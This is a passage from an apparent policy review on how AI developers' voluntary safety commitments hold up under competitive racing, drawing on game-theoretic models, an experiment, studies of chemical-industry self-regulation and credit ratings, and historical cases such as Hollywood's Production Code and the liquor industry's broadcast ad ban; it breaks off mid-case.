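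Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can never restart development once they stop, and each firm fears that its rival is the kind that will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing only its own) ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, both firms may stop at the same time, but faster detection gives each a reason to wait until it sees the other stop.

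In one numerical illustration, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. As detection speeds up, it reaches a point where stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Detection must then become about four times faster before a firm gains by stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, at least where firms already distrust each other.

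### More rivals and one-sided restraint

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, no one has time to respond. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The parameter e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind if another wins safely, and when e is 1, it minds that as much as a disaster.

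If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity e removes the risk for two teams. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

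In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if teams learn their own capabilities, whether or not they also learn their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Because teams choose only once, they can use what they learn to race harder, but not to respond to a rival that speeds up. The result therefore need not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness. Openness about capabilities is more useful while companies still have time to respond to each other.

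*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much one company could achieve by slowing down alone. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower development gives safety research more time. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field.

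When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance is 4.1%. If they race but every company has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, instead of 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%. If just one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

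These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the strength of competition until the companies in the model chose to race at that speed, so the model cannot show that real companies would race so fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and the common rule.

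Companies in Gan's model also choose their research share only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint later. The model may therefore understate how useful it is to act alone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, then past a certain point a firm that stops can count on its rival to stop too, because the rival no longer gains enough from continuing alone to justify the risk. One company's pause could then end the race, but only if the danger is already high and its rivals recognise this.

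### Pledges with penalties

None of these models includes a formal pledge. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds one to a race between two developers. In each round, a safe developer gives up some of its payoff and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and advances faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but may lose everything in a disaster if it took risks.

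If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers as a group are better off taking risks when the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, safe development prevails without outside help. Between these values, each developer has an incentive to take risks, although the group would do better if all were safe.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers sign an agreement to develop AI safely. If one signs and then cheats, either an outside institution slows it down or the other developer does, at some loss to itself. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but developers willing to sign abandon their own safeguards when they compete against it.

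In a simulation of 100 developers that tended to copy whoever was most successful, this arrangement made safe conduct more common in the middle range without discouraging risk-taking where the risk was low. But when penalties were inefficient, some developers signed and cheated. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that the conflict between individual and group interests shrinks if some developers have far more connections and influence than others.

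In Han and colleagues' model, developers choose whether to sign a pledge, but breaking it brings a penalty. The results therefore support adding penalties to voluntary pledges. They do not show that pledges without penalties, such as the White House ones, work. The model also counts only the developers' gains and losses, so "better off as a group" leaves out everyone else a disaster would hurt.

### People in a simulated race

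Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each participant played a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved the company forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

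The company that got furthest won a prize, but it could lose all its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

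The main findings come from analyses that were not preregistered. Participants were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had just been unsafe. For a participant who had just played safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of being unsafe were roughly 80–90% higher. The effect of race position, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both had been safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which only the participant had been unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

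The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, as one would expect from the repeated game, and weaker evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Participants risked only their own payments, which were small, and two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones. Participants made no promises, so the experiment cannot show whether a public commitment would have changed what they did.

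*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the same game to more than two companies and had AI language models play it. The paper reports that the models followed more extreme policies than people, whose play varied more. Researchers therefore cannot simply use language models to predict how human executives would behave.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

A company is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would gain by dropping its safeguards even when certain that all its rivals would keep theirs. Its payoff from dropping them alone (T) then exceeds its payoff when every company keeps them (R). If it would prefer to keep its safeguards under the same certainty, R exceeds T and it is in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Companies in an assurance game drop their safeguards only because they fear being the only ones to keep them.

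Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, set out a condition that covers both games. Let p be the probability that a rival keeps its safeguard, and let S be what a company earns if it keeps its own while the rival does not. The company should keep its safeguard if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely with more trust, larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller losses from being restrained alone, smaller gains from exploiting a restrained rival, and larger losses if everyone gives up restraint.

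Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if both it and its rival keep their safeguards (R), 2 if only the rival does (T), 1 if neither does (P) and 0 if only the company does (S). In this assurance game, the company should keep its safeguard if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If S falls to −2, it needs to be more than 75% sure. Restraint can therefore fail even when both companies want it, because each misjudges the other.

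Some executives describe their situation as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence of an assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down and would have good reason to sound willing to pause.

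The game the companies are in may depend on how dangerous the technology is. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does if the risk is low compared with the profits, but at high risk it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that even a small gain from racing can keep a race going. In one example, both firms would be better off at a safe pace, but the leader races because slowing down temporarily while its rival keeps racing would earn it about 1.5% less than racing from the start.

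The incentive to race also depends on the size of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between a race and a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. If W is small, losing safely is almost as good as winning, so a country has little reason to accept extra danger to move faster.

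Companies that disagree about the danger or the prize may be playing different games. A company that fears losing control of its AI may sincerely want a joint pause, while a rival that considers this unlikely prefers to race. Which game applies also depends on the type of harm. Loss of control would threaten the developers themselves, which favours the assurance game. A cyberattack carried out with a company's model would mostly harm other people, so the prisoner's dilemma is more plausible for safeguards against misuse.

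In an assurance game, a conditional promise is useful in itself. A company that promises to pause if its rivals pause does not risk being left behind, and it gives the others more reason to expect restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise achieves little unless rivals can detect a breach and respond to it, because each company would prefer to continue while the others pause. A competitor clause can then serve as the threat that deters breaches, if everyone knows what would trigger it. In both games, one important rival that never signs can release everyone else from a conditional promise.

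Turbulence weakens conditional promises in both games. In a prisoner's dilemma, it makes future punishment less of a threat. In an assurance game, it makes a rival's past behaviour a poorer guide to its next move, which lowers p.

Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but the reverse is not true. Nobody knows for certain which game the companies are in, so there is good reason to add monitoring and penalties to their promises even if their executives are sincere.

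### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that companies care only about their own payoffs from the race. Askell and colleagues make a similar simplification, though they call it a kind of "worst case scenario" and do not find it plausible. They warn that the assumption can also be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to behave ruthlessly has less reason to be careful.

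Among other things, these models leave out liability. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive. In the repeated game, these pressures would lower T, the payoff from defecting while others cooperate. They are weaker in AI, where buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed what the company could pay.

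A company that drops a safeguard may lose researchers who joined because of it, or find that regulators and customers no longer believe its other promises. Both effects can also lower T, but they depend on people finding out that the safeguard is gone. They suggest that restraint may be easier to sustain than the models imply, though none of the models measures by how much.

Several models also assume that being first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. If this is true of AI, companies have less incentive to race than these models imply.

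These models also largely leave out governments. Officials can change what every company earns even when no company has acted, which is the kind of change Emery and Trist called turbulent. The number h represents this only crudely, because every upheaval included in h cancels future punishment. A new law could instead make punishment more certain, which would raise d.

The models mostly concern the choice between going faster and being safer. They fit pause commitments best, because a pause slows a company down. A promise to publish test results or protect model weights usually delays a launch much less, so a company gains less by breaking it and needs less patience to keep it.

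## What statistical studies of other industries found

In 1989 the American chemical industry started Responsible Care, a program of pledges that, unlike those in Han and colleagues' model, carried no penalties. Federal law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could later compare plants in the program with plants outside it. Their work is some of the most detailed evidence on industry self-regulation, in which firms in an industry set and enforce their own rules, alone or through a joint body.

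### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, created the Responsible Care program after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. The association therefore required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

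Chemical companies set their own targets, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much, so a firm could have met it by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the program's first decade, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

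In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the program. These firms had the most to learn from it, but also the most to gain from being seen as similar to other firms.

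After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. Relative to similar plants, the yearly difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference was clearer in total emissions, where non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once the program began, while members' rose by less than 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members were getting cleaner too.

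King and Lenox also compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant in this test, but few firms had joined or left, so the test had little power to detect one. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the program had not made members improve faster, and much less confident that it had made them improve more slowly. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

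The hardest problem is that firms chose whether to join. A simple comparison makes the program look worse than it was if firms with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, and better than it was if firms that already planned to clean up joined. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey makes it easier for the whole company to join, but should not by itself change what Dow emits in Louisiana.

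A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase equaled roughly four years of reductions.

The method fails if a firm that develops cleaner technology in New Jersey then installs it in Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution per employee, and found a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that membership reduced pollution on average. Research on voluntary pollution programs in general is more divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe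 one group of economists who consider such programs quite effective and another who consider them useless or harmful.

Responsible Care did benefit its members. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the program began. This may be because membership improved the industry's reputation but not its conduct, which would be a clear case of decoupling. But the program also covered safety, where its record looks better.

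### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied accidents separately in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), using data on 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted an accident if it killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members also tended to be in more dangerous lines of business.

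The instrument this time was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the law already required it to reduce. A firm with a high share gave up little by promising to pollute less, so it was more likely to join. Filtering air before it leaves a plant does little to prevent explosions or falls, so this share should not affect accidents directly. On this estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a figure of only 0.66, which works out to a reduction of roughly 30%. Even this smaller effect would have saved about $180 million a year.

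The smaller estimate is safer to rely on. The data included only 304 accidents, and according to the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The slides also estimate that without the program, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.70 in a narrower category, which covered process failures such as leaks and fires, and accidents involving breaches of related safety rules. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the total includes the narrower category. The study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

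If the program did reduce accidents but not pollution, it was probably because preventing accidents cost firms less. An accident exposes a firm to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one by paying more attention. Responsible Care directed their attention to safety by having plants audit themselves and chief executives sign the reports. At regional meetings, the heads of leading firms put pressure on those who lagged behind. Workers had their own reasons to cooperate. To pollute less, a firm often had to redesign its production process or buy expensive equipment, and it might gain nothing in return because several of the chemicals it had to report were unregulated.

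The program therefore seems to have helped firms do what was already in their interest, and to have failed where they had to bear a cost for the benefit of others. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran concluded that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation, because the law largely determines what is in a firm's interest.

### When legal pressure makes self-policing real

King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care lacked penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who could find out what each firm was doing. The industry later partly addressed this. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its spokesman answered the criticism by pointing to a new mandatory security program with outside verification. In 2005 Responsible Care began to require independent certification of every member, according to *Third Party Certification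 and Self-Regulation*. The pollution and accident estimates all cover years before these outside checks.

King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programs rely on impartial checks and on pressure from governments or campaign groups. Short and Toffel tested the effect of government pressure directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves, and asked which of these later complied better with the law.

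Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings seem to conflict, since inspectors influence facilities partly through their power to punish. Short and Toffel explain the findings by arguing that some managers want to obey the law for its own sake. Regular inspection supports this motive, especially when rivals are inspected too, but a direct threat can undermine it. A manager who makes a promise under threat may also only want the threat to go away. Facilities with a poor record, where self-policing was most needed, were significantly less likely to follow through.

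Regulators did not choose which facilities to inspect at random, so inspection may not explain all of the difference. In a companion study, Toffel and Short found that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal toxic releases and that regulators then scrutinised them less. This was a reasonable reward, but if facilities keep their commitments because they are closely inspected, reducing scrutiny too far could make those commitments merely symbolic again.

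### Whether competition lowers standards

Regulators are only one source of pressure. A firm also has to keep its customers, and its rivals may offer them something easier.

Credit rating agencies have had this problem for decades. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors need accurate grades, but the borrower usually pays the agency and wants a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a smaller agency, Fitch, went from issuing less than a tenth of bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport.

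Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies' ratings changed as Fitch grew. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the older agencies gave firms slightly better ratings, as if one firm in five had moved up a step, such as from A− to A. The improvement was equivalent to one firm in nine moving up a step when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, and to one in 17 for individual bonds.

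The grades became less informative as well as higher, so some harm would remain even if everyone knew to discount them. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch had a small share, firms with a speculative or "junk" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade rating, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

Becker and Milbourn favor an explanation based on reputation. Careful work costs an agency money now but builds a reputation that brings in business later. If a new rival will take some of that business, the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. In repeated-game terms, competition reduces the future gains from restraint. Mistakes also come to light slowly, because many bonds run for ten or twenty years. Becker and Milbourn concluded that reputation works best when competition is modest, which is close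 to Campbell's view of responsible conduct in general.

Other economists have disputed the result. One objection is that Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict, although Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in those industries. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different control for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. It also found that stronger pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

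Vehicle inspections are a simpler case, because the customer is present and wants to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted price competition, so leniency was one of the few things a station could offer. Stations do not choose their locations at random, so the difference in pass rates may partly reflect differences in the cars from one area to another. Still, the finding about lost customers shows why a strict inspector with no wish to cheat might become more lenient.

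Caroline Flammer (2015) found the opposite in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* She studied large cuts in American import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, which exposed manufacturers to more foreign competition. Few individual firms could have arranged or prevented a tariff cut, so this is a cleaner test than counting the garages on a street. Compared with firms in industries without such cuts, the exposed firms increased their social and environmental efforts. Flammer argues that they did so to stand out from their foreign rivals. However, her ratings of these efforts counted policies and programs as well as results, so a member of Responsible Care could have scored well for its policies while polluting more than its neighbours.

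These results are compatible if competition gives customers more of what they want. Motorists want to pass inspections and borrowers want high credit ratings, so competition can lower standards. Some buyers of consumer goods prefer responsible companies, so competition for their business can raise standards. Regulation also matters. Catherine Hausman found no decline in safety at American nuclear plants after deregulation exposed them to market competition.

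### How long public promises last

All these studies measure conduct, but a promise can also fail because the company stops mentioning it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*) examined this by tracing 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a certain amount by 2020.

By the deadline, 88 companies (8%) had admitted missing their targets, and 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on theirs without notice. Most of the remaining companies reported success.

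The companies faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. News media covered only three of the 88 admitted failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from the stock market, the press or the agencies that rate companies' environmental performance. By contrast, when the companies first announced the targets, press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings improved.

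The figures probably make the companies look better than they should, because the companies chose their own targets, some of which may have been easy, and the pandemic cut many firms' emissions in the year of the deadline. But some of the targets that disappeared may have been met or replaced by stricter ones. The study covers promises that each company made alone, not joint pledges. When banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a joint climate pledge, the press reported their departures.

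### Applying the results to AI companies

AI companies' promises also differ in who benefits. A developer that protects its model weights from theft protects its own most valuable asset, much as a chemical firm does when it prevents an explosion. Safeguards against misuse mostly protect other people, so they are more like pollution control. The chemical studies suggest that without outside pressure, companies will keep their promises about security better than their promises to prevent misuse.

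The competition studies apply most directly to those who test the models. If AI developers can choose and pay their outside testers, the testers will be in the same position as a rating agency or a garage, and more competition among them could make the tests easier to pass. The effect of competition on developers depends on the customer. A bank buying an AI system may want it to be hard to manipulate, and competition for that bank's business would favour safeguards. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's models, and a rival could win its business by offering fewer limits.

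The game-theoretic models left open how much reputation a company loses by dropping a safeguard. For emissions targets, the climate study found that the loss was close to zero. AI companies get far more attention than the average firm with a climate target, and enthusiasts compare each new version of a safety framework with the old one. The wording of a major commitment is therefore less likely to disappear unnoticed, but a minor commitment, such as a promise to publish a certain kind of report, quite possibly could.

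There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because thousands of chemical plants had to report the same emissions every year. They wrote that in many industries such an investigation "would be almost impossible", and AI is one of those industries. METR found only twelve companies with a published framework, and there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model creates. Even 304 serious accidents were too few for a precise estimate of what Responsible Care achieved, and researchers cannot use the same method on AI catastrophes that have not happened.

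The statistical designs also remove much of what makes an environment turbulent. To isolate the effect of Fitch's growth, Becker and Milbourn subtracted whatever changed for all industries in the same year. King and Lenox compared plants with others in the same line of business and the same year. These are sensible ways to study one cause at a time, but a new technology or a reversal of government policy affects every firm at once, so these methods remove its effect from the comparison. In AI, the technology, the government's demands and the number of rivals all changed within three years, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a developer might keep strict limits under competition because its customers value them, and then lose those customers when officials penalise it for the limits.

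King and Lenox suggested that future researchers find out whether self-regulation can withstand "unexpected disturbances such as accidents or social changes".

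## Historical cases in which self-regulation collapsed

Hollywood studios, American distillers, Wall Street investment banks and a worldwide group of commercial banks all accepted rules that no law required. All four arrangements ended after conditions changed, but in different ways. Sometimes a company breaks a rule to gain on its rivals, and the rivals follow. In other cases, whoever enforces the rule first loses the power to punish, and companies then break it because they can. Companies break the rule either way, so the best evidence of which happened is whether they did so before or after enforcement weakened. Because all four cases are failures, they can show how voluntary rules end, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

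### Hollywood's Production Code, 1934–1968

For over thirty years, the major American film studios followed a private rulebook, the Motion Picture Production Code, that banned nudity, profanity and much else. Crime had to end in punishment, and clergymen could not be villains. The Code also barred romances between black and white characters, and its administrators stopped Warner Bros. from making a film about Nazi concentration camps because it would have shown a foreign country in a bad light. Few people now regret the Code's end, but it is a rare example of an industry strictly enforcing a private rule for decades and then losing the ability to enforce it.

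The film studios wanted protection from government censorship. In 1915 the Supreme Court allowed states to censor films, which it called "a business pure and simple". State and city boards then demanded different cuts, and a ban in a large market could cost a studio much of its investment. In 1922 the studios formed a trade association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general. That year he defeated a proposal for a Massachusetts censorship board at the polls by 563,173 votes to 208,252.

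*Show Stoppers* (Koppes, 2012) treats the Code as a business tool. The largest companies had borrowed heavily to build theatres, and Warner Bros. alone owed $113 million in 1930. To cover these fixed costs, they needed films that could play to anyone, so they did not want to restrict some films to adults.

The association adopted the Code in March 1930, and the studios largely ignored it for four years. In 1931 a screenwriter told *The Hollywood Reporter* that the Code was "not even a joke any more". The official who reviewed the films had a small staff for about 500 films a year and could only try to persuade the studios. If a studio appealed, other studios made the final decision. Racy and violent films also sold tickets during the Depression.

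Outside pressure then increased. Some reformers called for a national censorship board, and in 1934 the Archbishop of Cincinnati founded the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to see only films that did not offend Christian morality. The United States had about twenty million Catholics, many of them in the cities where the studios owned their best theatres. In June 1934 the association created the Production Code Administration and put Joseph Breen, a prominent Catholic layman, in charge. According to *Censorship and Self-Regulation*, the association's members agreed to submit scripts and finished films to Breen's office and to release nothing without its seal of approval.

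The seal had force because five companies (Paramount, Warner Bros., Twentieth Century-Fox, RKO and Loew's, the parent of MGM) made and distributed films and also owned many of the leading theatres. Koppes estimates that their chains owned about 20% of American theatres but took 50–80% of the revenue from showing films. In cities of more than 100,000 people, they owned 70% of the theatres that showed new films first, according to EBSCO's *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters*. The trade paper Harrison's Reports (1954) recalled that a film without a seal could not play in the country's important theatres. An independent producer who ignored Breen therefore had little hope of recovering the cost of a film.

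The studios began to comply with the Code in 1934, even though its wording hardly changed, the Depression continued, and racy films presumably remained profitable. The seal may not be the only cause, because the threat of a Catholic boycott arrived in the same year. Still, the studios stopped breaking the Code when doing so became expensive, although they had plenty of commercial reasons to break it both before and after 1934.

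#### What changed after the war

The companies' control of theatres also exposed them to antitrust law. The Justice Department sued them in 1938, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1948 in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*. The final judgment is dated 8 February 1950 (U.S. Department of Justice, 1950). The decree, as printed in the *Year book of motion pictures* (1951), gave the major companies three years to separate their theatres from the rest of their business. An independent theatre owner had no stake in the studios' common rules and could book a film without a seal if it would fill seats.

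Television let families stay home for entertainment, but its broadcasting code was even stricter than Hollywood's Code, so the studios now had more to gain from films that television could not show. Foreign producers, who had never agreed to the Code, were already offering such films, including Vittorio De Sica's *Bicycle Thieves*, which reached American theatres in 1949.

The threat of government censorship also weakened. New York officials had revoked the licence of *The Miracle*, a short Italian film, as sacrilegious, and its distributor, Joseph Burstyn, sued. In *Burstyn v. Wilson*, on 26 May 1952, the Supreme Court unanimously gave films the protection of the First Amendment and overturned its 1915 decision. New York's censors were still licensing films more than a decade later, but the ruling weakened one of the studios' main reasons for having a Code, which was to avoid government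 censorship.

#### Who broke ranks, and how long it took

The first well-known defiance came before either ruling, in 1946, when the independent producer Howard Hughes put *The Outlaw* into general release without a seal. The film made money, which shows that the companies never had complete control of theatres.

In 1953, the deadline year for separating the theatres, United Artists released Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* and became the first member of the association to distribute a film without a seal. Breen's office had complained of the film's "unacceptably light attitude towards seduction, illicit sex, chastity, and virginity", according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Eeek! A Virgin! The Film “The Moon is Blue” Premiers*. After it did well in a few cities, United Artists released it nationwide, and it was a success. United Artists owned no theatres, so it had less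 to lose than the big five if the existing system broke down.

The Code took another fifteen years to disappear, and the association weakened it mainly through revisions and exceptions. In 1956 the association rewrote the rules to allow films about prostitution, adultery and interracial relationships. Columbia's agreement with the association did not cover subsidiaries, so the studio bought a distributor of foreign art films that year. United Artists did the same in 1958. On appeal, the association voted 6–3 to approve *The Pawnbroker* (1964), which showed bare breasts, and called it a "special and unique case". When the administration refused a seal to *Blowup* in 1966, MGM released the film under the name of a company it had created for the purpose. That year the association replaced the long Code with eleven general points, and on 1 November 1968 it replaced those with age ratings.

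The ratings left the association in charge but required much less of its members. A studio could now make almost any film if it accepted the matching rating. The ratings divided the audience by age, which the studios had rejected in the 1930s, when they needed every film to suit everyone.

#### Two explanations

One explanation for the Code's end is that the Paramount decision took away the means of enforcing it. *Harrison's Reports* supports this view, since it described losing the important theatres as the penalty for lacking a seal "in the days before theatre divorcement". The other explanation is that audiences changed and the studios followed them. *The Decline of the Code* includes both explanations, listing the two Supreme Court rulings alongside more liberal public attitudes, foreign films and television's effect on ticket sales.

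The order of events favours the first explanation for why members began to defect. In the late 1930s, money was tight and daring films had an audience, but the studios obeyed. A member openly released a film without a seal only after the courts had ordered the companies to give up their theatres. The second explanation better accounts for the pace of the collapse. If only enforcement had mattered, the Code should have collapsed by the mid-1950s, but most studios kept submitting their films. The Legion of Decency could still organise a boycott, although by then a boycott no longer guaranteed that a film would fail.

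The Code therefore collapsed mainly because the body enforcing it lost its power. Defection followed and spread slowly. AI companies' safety frameworks have never had this kind of enforcement, because a developer does not need its rivals' approval to reach customers.

### The liquor industry's ban on broadcast advertising, 1936–1996

American distillers voluntarily kept their advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. President Clinton (1997), in *Letter to the Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission*, credited them with understanding that such advertising could reach children. But Regulation's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998) describes the ban as a concession to people angry about the repeal of Prohibition. A political concession loses its purpose once the anger fades, and by 1996 the distillers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, was calling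 the ban an anachronism.

Brewers and winemakers had made no such promise. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits fell from 44% to 29% of the American alcohol market, while beer rose from 45% to 59%. Distillers sold about 200 million cases in 1979, their best year, and about 135 million in 1996. Analysts had several explanations for the decline, including healthier lifestyles and tougher drink-driving laws, so advertising was probably only one cause. But brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, and distillers resented being unable to do the same.

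In autumn 1995, executives at Seagram, the maker of Crown Royal whisky, wrote a 27-page memorandum on how to abandon the ban. They chose to start quietly on cable and local stations instead of announcing a new policy or launching a big national campaign. The growth of cable helped because it offered channels where a single advertisement would attract little notice.

The Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported at the time that Seagram had shown its Crown Royal advertisement in March 1996, during an equestrian event on cable. Many accounts date the breach to June, when Seagram advertised the whisky on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* described the June version, in which one dog was an "obedience school graduate" and another, carrying the whisky, was the "valedictorian". Critics noticed that it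 aired in the month of school graduations.

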